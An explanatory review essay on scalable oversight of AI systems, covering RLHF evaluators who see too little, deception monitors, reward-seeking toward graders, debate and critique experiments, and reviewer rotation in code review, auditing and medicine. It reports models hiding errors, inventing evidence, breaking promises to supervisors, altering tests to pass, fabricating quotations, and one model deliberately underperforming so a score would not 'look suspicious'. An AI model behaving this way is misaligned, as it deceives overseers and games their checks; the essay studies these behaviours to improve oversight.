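A reviewer who sees everything the agent did may still misjudge it. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from *human misprediction*, where people give feedback before they know how the AI's answer will affect them. For example, a patient may rate a reassuring reply highly and only later find out that it was wrong.

### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

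Early experiments with simulated evaluators showed the predicted behavior. In one that Lang and Forré describe, a language model made it look as if it had completed a checklist by editing a file that the evaluator could not see.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate the output of two small models that are now very old. One answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They could consult the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, far too much for most people to read in three minutes.

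Wen and colleagues trained the models with automatic rewards rather than these evaluators' judgments. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

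| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. When a model had been trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its output less accurately than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including quotations with statistics. The programs it wrote were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. One wrong program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first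 test an evaluator wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious problems with this experiment. In the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only the beginning of the story, which in 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. Because the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether it had, training could mainly teach it to sound correct.

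Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full story for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. When they went back to the missing and shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The pattern did not return, however, so the original result also depended on other details of the setup. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two setups, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

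Wen and colleagues replied that they had set the limits deliberately, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. That is true of some evaluation, but their paper had presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention that the reward model lacked the story. The experiment therefore does not show how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The new results fit the theory well, since training improved accuracy once the relevant facts were available. But the replication restored the story to both the model and the reward model, so it can't show how much the reward model's access mattered by itself.

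### Letting a monitor read the whole record

Debate and critique are meant to help an evaluator judge the output she sees. Another approach is for a second model to examine everything the agent did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and reports any deception it finds. A fixed verifier checks the report against the record. If the report is right, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty.

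Deception no longer benefits an agent when the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains by looking better than it is. In the first row of the CUDA table, hiding errors has an apparent return of 5 and showing them has 3.5, so the average penalty for hiding would have to exceed 1.5. Because hidden failures happen only half the time, a monitor that always caught them would need to impose a penalty of more than 3 for each one. Li and colleagues prove that their method can still work when the verifier makes mistakes, if the mistakes are small enough that honest reporting is still the monitor's best choice and the penalty is large enough.

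In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also increased the number of tasks completed without deception by 15.3% in a search test and 39.8% in a simulated online shop. It still helped when the monitor was weaker than the agent. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and a stronger agent might deceive in ways that neither the monitor nor the verifier recognizes.

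The monitor can also find only what is in the record. It would catch an agent that suppressed error messages, because the command is recorded, but it would miss the wrong advice about the blood-pressure tablet, because the record would show an AI that looked up the chart and reported it faithfully.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can learn to hide errors simply because hiding them earned better ratings, without representing the evaluator. A more capable model may instead learn to work out what its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model then behaves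 the same way as a well-intentioned one.

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the preferences of their grader and their developer's leadership. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

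| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word, even though the same documents described a leadership that preferred completion. A similar gap appeared in a test of whether the models would falsify reports.

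Højmark and colleagues also used this method on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. This is good evidence that the models became more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than just better at absorbing documents. However, the increase was small or uncertain in some tests, and all the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

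Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by altering the tests. On one of the style choices, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a reward signal from *evaluator modeling*, in which a model adjusts its behavior to features of the evaluation. The two call for different remedies. If an agent hides errors only because evaluators can't see them, showing evaluators the commands it ran removes the advantage of hiding them. But showing a grader more does not stop a model from seeking reward. Such a model may behave well while it believes that a grader is watching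 and rewards good behavior, and there is little reason to expect the same when it believes otherwise.

A reward-seeking model may also find blind spots that training never rewarded it for using, because it can reason about what a reviewer would check. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model wrote this reasoning down, so a reviewer could find it. In Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model from 2026, monitoring of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of those episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

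## Judging answers without the source or the correct answer

If evaluators who see too little of an AI's work can teach it to hide errors, one remedy is to give them more information. Most methods of scalable oversight use AI systems to provide it, through arguments, quotations or criticism. But this information comes from the same kind of system as the output under review, so the value of each method depends on what information evaluators receive and whether they can check it without trusting the AI.

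Some researchers think arguments and checkable evidence can replace the judge's own knowledge. Others think they work only if the judge can verify some of the material independently, and that even then a persuasive selection of true quotations can mislead her.

### A story that the judge cannot read

To test how well people can judge answers without the source, researchers need a judge who lacks the facts of the case but is otherwise as capable as the experts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question about a story, with two possible answers, but could not read the story. General knowledge hardly helped, because the stories were invented. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

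In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two experts who have the story argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win. In *consultancy*, the comparison condition, a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers give the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which represents the worst case of RLHF, where evaluators can't tell true outputs from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A doctor who has to approve a draft is also in this position.

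The experts could quote short passages, and the software highlighted any text that matched the story word for word. The judge could therefore be sure that these *verified quotations* were genuine, whether or not she trusted the expert quoting them. The correct answers came from QuALITY, an existing reading test whose annotators had read the stories without a time limit.

The experts in this study were mostly university debaters, though Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but all their experts were AI models, and their judges included both people and AI models. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

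| Judges and experts | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Reader with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| AI judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

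Debate did not help people judging GPT-4, which was bad at debating and even worse at lying. It quoted less than half as much of the story as the human experts did. When it acted as a consultant, its lies were obvious so often that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

The 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy among human experts is barely statistically significant. Michael and colleagues also added consultancy four months after the debates began, with somewhat different participants. But Khan and colleagues found the same advantage for human judges under more controlled conditions.

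### Arguments or evidence

The best evidence that a debate can replace the source comes from the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues. They answered 88% of questions correctly after seeing at most 900 words of debate about a story several times as long. Readers with the story had scored 89% in earlier research, although the 89% is probably low for questions as clear as these. The judges also had a good idea of when they were right. In the 65% of cases where they were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time.

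Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. If this continues with stronger models, debate will improve along with the systems it supervises. The result for consultancy is less secure, because a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, and the AI judge scored only 54%. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the AI judge in an earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore used a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Training models to win debates still made the judge more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not.

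The same study by Khan and colleagues contains the best evidence for the opposing view. They let the AI experts use arguments alone, quotations alone, or both. The AI judge did worse with arguments alone than with both, and did much better with quotations alone. The experts' own words helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out.

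A verified quotation can also mislead. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, although every highlighted passage was genuine. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

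These were errors of omission. Reviewers of such errors usually have no one who has both the source and a reason to point out what is missing. Debate gives them that person, but it fails when the person doesn't point out the omission. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had not used an important piece of evidence.

A small part of a source can be enough to check claims against, provided nobody chose it to win an argument. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, AI judges kept 98% of their ability to find errors when they saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims they were checking. Using judge models that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for a missing source.

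A debate is also a poor substitute for a source the judge could read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on three sets of questions about hidden articles. Debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all of them did best when they were given the article.

### Misleading a judge with true evidence

A forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, studies the selection of evidence without any arguments. A small neural network classifies an image into one of ten classes from only four of its 36 cells, all of them genuine. On handwritten digits, the network is right 61% of the time when the four cells are random and 99% of the time when a helpful agent with access to the correct answer picks them.

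Suppose instead that the agent's only goal is to have its answer accepted. It can name any digit and then show whichever four cells make that digit look most likely. The post reports tests of such agents on six sets of images. When the judge had learned from random cells, the agent's answers became less accurate on all six sets as it searched harder for convincing evidence, by between 3.1% and 22.8%. When an opponent chose half of the cells, accuracy stayed roughly level.

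The judge didn't need the opponent when it could learn how the agent selects evidence. After training on the agent's own selections, the judge identified 95.8% of the handwritten digits under consultancy, compared with at most 92.3% under debate. But this training used the true label of every image. Nobody has such labels for the questions on which people most need oversight, and a human judge couldn't practice on thousands of questions even if the labels existed.

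AI judges may also tend not to label a true statement as misleading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave fact-checking models a separate verdict for conflicting evidence, which covered claims that are literally true but leave out context. It reports that the models used this verdict less often than their instructions allowed.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the AI argues for something false. A consultant that is wrong half the time is a much worse adviser than most current models. When Kenton and colleagues counted only cases where the consultant defended an answer it had chosen itself, it was right on 88% of the questions about hidden articles. Judges were then more accurate overall with a consultant than with a debate, because they usually agreed with it and it was usually right. But they were about as convinced by its wrong answers as by its right ones, and they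 noticed wrong answers much more often in debates. Debate may therefore be better when the goal is to catch errors, even if consultancy is better for getting answers.

### When the judge can see everything

The experiments with stories test judges who lack facts. In other experiments, the judge has the whole problem in front of her but is less capable than the AI, so a debate can only help her notice information she already has. In a 2024 study of this second setting, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave weaker AI judges little or no benefit over answering directly on questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge.

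In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that the benefit of debate depends on the models. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's verdicts were checked against test cases and hidden solutions. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

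In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. For example, if a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can trace that input through the code without trusting the critic. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account that adds mathematics, also concludes that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability.

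In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on obscure scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers wrote one true and one false statement on each point, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both. The share of judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy made no significant difference.

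Accuracy improved after the debate, but from a low base. The percentages work out to 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not significant. The highest accuracy, 65.3%, came from combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote.

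Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but this could be due to chance.

Human judges therefore gained far less here than in the experiments with stories. The two kinds of study differ in too many ways to compare directly, but we would expect this gap if verified quotations account for much of the gain. A judge who reads two confident accounts of 1970s aviation policy, with no document to check them against, has to decide mainly by how plausible each one sounds.

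### Critiques written by models

A simpler method is to have a model list the faults in an answer. According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that such critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code. The models writing the critiques also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at critiquing, but their own outputs were harder to critique.

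In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one critique provided nearly all the benefit of a debate, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Critique is therefore an efficient method when the judge can check each complaint. If a critic says that a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, a doctor needs the original notes to tell whether the omission is real.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what critiques do during training. A weaker model judged another model's solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to win the judge's approval without being right. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained comments falsely attributed to the judge or another participant. The judge's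 approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes the same problem in other judges that have no reference answer.

Kenton and colleagues then trained a critic alongside the solver and rewarded it when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the share of correct answers held steady near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the answer checker provided the rewards. The critic raised the peak by only two points, but preventing the later collapse matters more, because developers without correct answers would not know when to stop training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *debate with self play best of n optimization*, saw a similar effect on ten coding questions, where picking the solutions a judge rated highest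 lowered accuracy and adding a critic prevented this.

The critic's incentives led it to attack correct solutions, even when its instructions told it to confirm them. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely made up quotations and the judge accepted them. The judge had both the problem and the solution, so it could have checked every quotation. A tool like the one in the story experiments would have caught the made-up quotations automatically. Letting the solver reply to the critic also helped, although its replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations.

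Critiques can also go back to the model that wrote the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that comments from a weaker model can help a stronger one make better use of what it already knows. The comments can be as loose as a general direction, provided they aren't misleading. Missing information can make them misleading. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a model had to follow a set of instructions and then revise its answer using comments from a judge that had not seen those instructions. The share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling it to revise without giving it any comments raised the share to 87%.

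### Non-experts who supervise and experts who score

Another kind of experiment measures how well a person can supervise a model that knows more than she does. A non-expert works with the model on a task without help from experts, as she would in real use. Experts who know the correct answer then assess the result. Researchers call this *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the experts'.

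Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people answered questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. These people did better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the experiment used fixed answer labels in place of experts and resembled a consultancy in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

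In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple form of oversight. They suggest that the apparent benefit may have come from people just answering the questions they already knew the answers to, rather than from successful supervision.

A person can outscore an AI with its help without evaluating any of its answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, the AI gets 70 right, and the person knows the answers to 30. If she answers those 30 herself and copies the AI on the rest, she gets about 49 more right, for a total of about 79. That is more than the AI's 70 and far more than the roughly 48 she would get by guessing on the questions she didn't know. Her gain over the AI comes entirely from the nine or so questions that she knew and the AI got wrong.

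To rule this out, researchers can record what people believe before they get any help, as Carro and colleagues did, or ask questions that nobody could know anything about in advance, like those about the stories.

In some tasks the non-expert knows something that the experts don't. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers a person who wants software but can't fully describe it or check the result. A model turns her request into a detailed list of requirements, and the benchmark is what expert supervision would achieve. An expert can tell whether the requirements describe a program that would work, but whether they are correct also depends on what she had in mind, which she knows better than the expert does.

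### Facts that none of the debaters has

In the story experiments, the answer was always in the text and both debaters had the text. The stopped blood-pressure tablet is a harder case. Suppose two AI systems can read the patient's chart and debate whether she should be taking the tablet. The one arguing for it can quote the chart, but software can verify only that the quoted words are there. The one arguing against it is right but has nothing to quote, because nobody recorded the telephone call. A careful judge would probably choose the wrong side, and might be more confident than without the debate.

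The losing debater could still be useful, for example by suggesting that the judge phone the patient, which the judge could do without trusting the debater. The story experiments do not test this use of debate, because the judges could question the experts but not look anything up. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, which is less surprising if the debaters' best evidence was already in the transcript.

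Sometimes the judge has a fact that the debaters lack. Michael and colleagues observe that in real use the right answer can depend on the situation of the person asking, which the debaters would have to learn from a profile, infer or ask about. They suggest that debaters might question the judge before committing to an answer. If the judge were the doctor who made the call, a question about recent changes to the patient's treatment might well make the debate unnecessary.

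## What to do when reviewers rotate

An AI agent can work on one project day and night for weeks, but the people who supervise it go home, take holidays and change jobs. Each new reviewer lacks some of the previous reviewer's knowledge of the case, but also hasn't yet got used to its faults. Software teams and auditors have long experience of both effects.

### Familiarity in code review

Before a change goes into a program, another engineer usually reads it as a *diff*, a list of the lines the change adds and removes. The case here is the codebase, and case knowledge includes why the code is built the way it is, which a diff rarely shows.

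*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that when Microsoft engineers reviewed a part of the codebase they had no earlier exposure to, the people who had written the changes found only 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, the rate was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. Engineers therefore needed only a few reviews to reach that average, whereas Norwegian GPs said they needed at least a year to build up extensive knowledge of a patient.

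Some of this rise may come from selection, because a team may stop requesting reviews from people whose first comments were unhelpful. A comment can also be useful without catching an error. Only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about keeping the code easy to maintain.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, with 374 in which reviewers missed one. It measured a reviewer's familiarity with a file as the share of the file's earlier reviews that she had done. The odds ratio for familiarity was 1.83. As the study defines it, this means that a reviewer with a 50% chance of catching a defect in a file she had never reviewed would have a 65% chance if she had done all of its earlier reviews. Having done more reviews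 across the whole project did not help, and adding reviewers made no significant difference.

How often reviewers caught a defect depended heavily on its kind. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which an engineer can recognize from a line or two. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly and 3 of 65 uses of a resource after it had expired. Those defects are harder to catch because they depend on code elsewhere.

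These proportions may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for security keywords, and the missed ones by tracing known vulnerabilities back to the reviews that had approved them. The keyword search would find defects with well-known names more easily.

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, classified 2,500 comments from an open-source project and found no significant link between a comment's usefulness and how often the reviewer had reviewed that file before. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out anything like the doubling at Microsoft, at least in this project. Experience writing code for the project did help. Open-source contributors can choose which changes to review, so people who comment on an unfamiliar file may already understand the code around it.

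The two open projects also had different results for reviewers and authors who often work together. In Chromium OS, such pairs caught slightly more security defects. In the other project, Turzo and Bosu found that these reviewers' comments were slightly less useful and more often false alarms, and they recommend discouraging frequent pairings.

Reviewers may find it harder to become familiar with code written by AI. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that comments about understanding the code made up 31% of human reviewers' comments on code written by people, but 17% of their comments on code written by AI agents. Reviewers of agents' code more often just suggested a change, without asking a question or identifying a weakness. Perhaps they asked less because no colleague was there to answer. But an engineer who asks fewer questions probably learns less about code she will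 have to review again.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop. Large volumes of AI-written code lead to shallow reviews, which create "comprehension debt", roughly the gap between the code a team owns and the code its members understand. That debt makes the next review even shallower. The paper builds this theory from practitioners' opinions, so the loop is plausible but has not been measured.

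If another AI takes over the review, it still needs context. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a reviewer can often comment on naming or readability from the diff alone, but must understand the whole change and how the program will behave to find functional defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists incorrect feedback caused by a lack of "unwritten project knowledge" among the problems with AI review.

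### What newcomers notice

An anesthesiologist who takes over during an operation may find an error that the first one missed, but the changeover can also cause one. When researchers asked anesthesia staff about past incidents, accounts of changeovers differed sharply between two hospitals. At one, staff recalled as many incidents caused by changeovers as exposed by them. Such interviews can't show how common either outcome is, because nobody knows what fraction of incidents the staff remembered. The randomized trial in Germany measured only the net effect of a changeover, which was near zero.

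American rules require a company's lead audit partner, the senior accountant responsible for checking its accounts, to leave the client after five years, partly so that a newcomer can take a "fresh look". In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) studied 3,852 changes of partner at 3,333 companies between 2008 and 2014. They found that audit quality did not decline on average as partners stayed longer, and they found little support for a fresh-look benefit after a change.

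One of their results is consistent with such a benefit. Companies were more likely to announce a *restatement*, a correction to accounts already published, in the two years after a new partner arrived. The accounts that later needed correcting were no more common at any particular point in a partner's tenure. We would expect this pattern if mistakes occurred at a steady rate and new partners found more of them. An announcement was also more likely in the first year after the lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work left together. But some of these corrections may concern the new partners' own first audits, and Gipper and colleagues found no similar pattern in their other measures of quality.

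The benefits and drawbacks of rotation show more clearly when a company changes its whole audit firm. In the first year, new firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, but the regulator's inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. A new firm may well be better at seeing the client's problems but worse at doing the audit. However, companies don't change auditors at random, and a company in trouble might both switch firms and have weak controls.

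Earlier studies disagree. As Gipper and colleagues summarize them, quality after mandatory rotation fell in one study, rose in two and did not change in another. As tenure lengthened, quality declined in two studies, improved in two, and improved and then declined in one. Many of these studies used small samples or came from countries with different rules. The American data don't cover what happens after ten or fifteen years with one client, because the law limits the relationship to five.

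New partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year after a rotation, while fees fell. For large and complex clients, Gipper and colleagues found signs that the next partner had started "shadowing" the outgoing one before the change. Partners recorded relatively more hours in the final year of the old partner's term, and the new partner's hours did not rise afterwards as they did at smaller clients. The extra effort may be one reason quality held steady, so the result does not show that a firm can safely rotate reviewers without preparation.

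### When the AI writes the handoff note

An outgoing auditor can explain the case to the next auditor. When people take turns supervising an AI system, the system can write the summary for the next reviewer, since it has worked on the case throughout. This saves time, but the reviewer then gets both the work and the background for judging it from the system under review.

AI chart summaries do much the same job as handoff notes, and their main fault in Kahl and colleagues' study was omissions. People also leave things out of handoffs. An AI note could easily be more complete than a tired doctor's and still be worse for catching the AI's errors.

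Suppose an AI system overlooks an important fact in 10% of cases and produces a wrong draft each time. A human colleague who writes the handoff notes omits the fact in 20% of cases, independently of what the AI overlooked. The draft is then wrong and the notes fail to expose the error in 2% of cases (0.1 × 0.2). If the AI writes the notes, it omits the fact in only 10% of cases, but the draft is wrong in all of them. The AI's notes are more complete but leave five times as many errors unexposed. A separate model working from the original sources would probably fall between the two, depending on how often it overlooked the same facts.

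The stopped blood-pressure tablet shows how such an error can get past one reviewer after another. Suppose that this time the doctor recorded her telephone call in a free-text note but left the drug list unchanged. The AI misses the note, and its summary for Monday's covering doctor lists one tablet every morning. He approves the draft reply to the patient because it matches the summary. On Tuesday the pharmacy asks for a renewal. The summary now adds that a doctor confirmed the dose on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor renews the prescription. On Wednesday the third doctor sees a drug on the list, a confirmed dose and a fresh prescription, which all come from one outdated entry but look like three pieces of evidence.

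If each of the three doctors had a 30% chance of opening the original notes and seeing the line about the call, all three would miss the error about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If they all relied on the summary, they would miss it every time.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an AI system's stored memory can become "silently authoritative" when the system reuses material from an earlier session as established knowledge. They recommend labeling each stored item with its origin. In the example, Monday's approval could carry the label "checked against AI summary only". Tuesday's doctor would then know that the approval added no information about whether the patient should be taking the tablet.

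### Staffing arrangements compared

The arrangements below protect different things, and a team can combine them. Researchers have studied some of them in medicine, auditing or software, but it is an inference that any of them apply to supervising AI agents in shifts.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer throughout | Memory of facts nobody wrote down | No cover when she is away, and she may stop questioning what she knows | Observational studies in medicine and software, with mixed results |
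| Overlapping reviewers | The chance to ask the outgoing person | Two people's time at each change | Signs that audit firms do it, but no separate estimate of its effect on errors |
| Case file kept by people | Decisions and the reasons for them | A few minutes per decision, and a wrong entry misleads everyone | Better handoffs went with fewer errors in hospitals, in before-and-after studies |
| Raw sources with random spot checks | A way to find faults in the AI's summaries | Reading time, and most one-off errors escape | Inference from sampling arithmetic |
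| Newcomer paired with a familiar reviewer | Fresh questions, with someone who can answer them | Two people's time throughout | Inference from studies of relief and rotation, which conflict |
| Planted errors | No knowledge, but a measure of how much reviewers catch | Preparation, and the risk that one goes live | Researchers use them in experiments, and Kasneci and Kasneci propose them for routine use |

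Tests of AI reviewers also give some support for keeping a written case file. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short programs and had AI models review them. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes and each program came with a description of what it should do. The reviewer found the bugs by comparing the code with the description, so the experiment mostly confirmed that descriptions work. In later experiments, which included rules from specialized fields, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One program calculated rates using the wrong interpolation method. In all five reviews, the model missed this error, raised a plausible concern about sorting instead, and declared the program correct.

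Each experiment used only five programs, so the detection rates are weak evidence about AI review in general. The example is still useful because a written description of the intended method would give any reviewer, human or machine, something to compare the code with. The description would help less if the AI that wrote the code had also written the description.

### One agent, three shifts

Suppose an AI agent spends three weeks rebuilding a company's ordering system. Engineers supervise it in three eight-hour shifts and approve about 60 changes a day. On the second day, the company's lawyer phones the engineer on duty and asks her to keep an old table of orders because of a lawsuit. She tells the agent, which leaves the table alone. A week later, the agent's working summary no longer includes the instruction. During a night shift, the agent proposes deleting several tables that no program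 uses. The tests pass, and the summary accurately describes the tables as unused.

A night engineer who has never heard of the lawsuit has no reason to object to the deletion. It would be right at another company with identical code, so neither expertise nor a closer reading of the diff would reveal the error.

The engineer who took the call would probably catch it, but she can't work 24 hours a day. If every change had to wait for her, the agent would be idle two thirds of the time. The company could instead make her the owner of the project and require her approval only for changes that can't be undone. That would cause a few delays, but it would protect the table as long as she remembered the call and someone recognized which changes were permanent.

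A 30-minute overlap at each shift change would add an hour and a half of paid time per day, about 6% of the total. The outgoing engineer could describe what worried her, and the incoming one could ask questions. But some facts would still be lost. If engineers passed on 90% of the important facts at each handoff and nobody recovered the rest, only 35% would remain after ten handoffs, or a little over three days.

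A case file would prevent this loss for any fact someone wrote down. An entry might read, "Keep the old orders table until the lawsuit ends. Source: call from the company lawyer. Ask her before deleting." It should give the source so that a later engineer can check whether the instruction still applies. The agent should be able to read the file but not edit or shorten it, or the file would gradually become another AI summary. The file is probably the protection against this error that takes the least effort, provided that engineers consult it. A simple program could also hold any change that touches a table named in the file.

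Spot checks would help less with the lost table. The agent must not choose the sample, so suppose the engineers pick six of each day's 60 changes at random and compare them with the original requests, messages and logs. They have a 10% chance of picking the deletion, and the original call appears in those sources only if someone recorded it. Spot checks are better at finding a repeated fault. If the agent's summaries leave out something important in 5% of changes, and the engineers recognize every such omission they check, they have about a one-in-four chance of finding one on the first day and nearly a 90% chance within a week.

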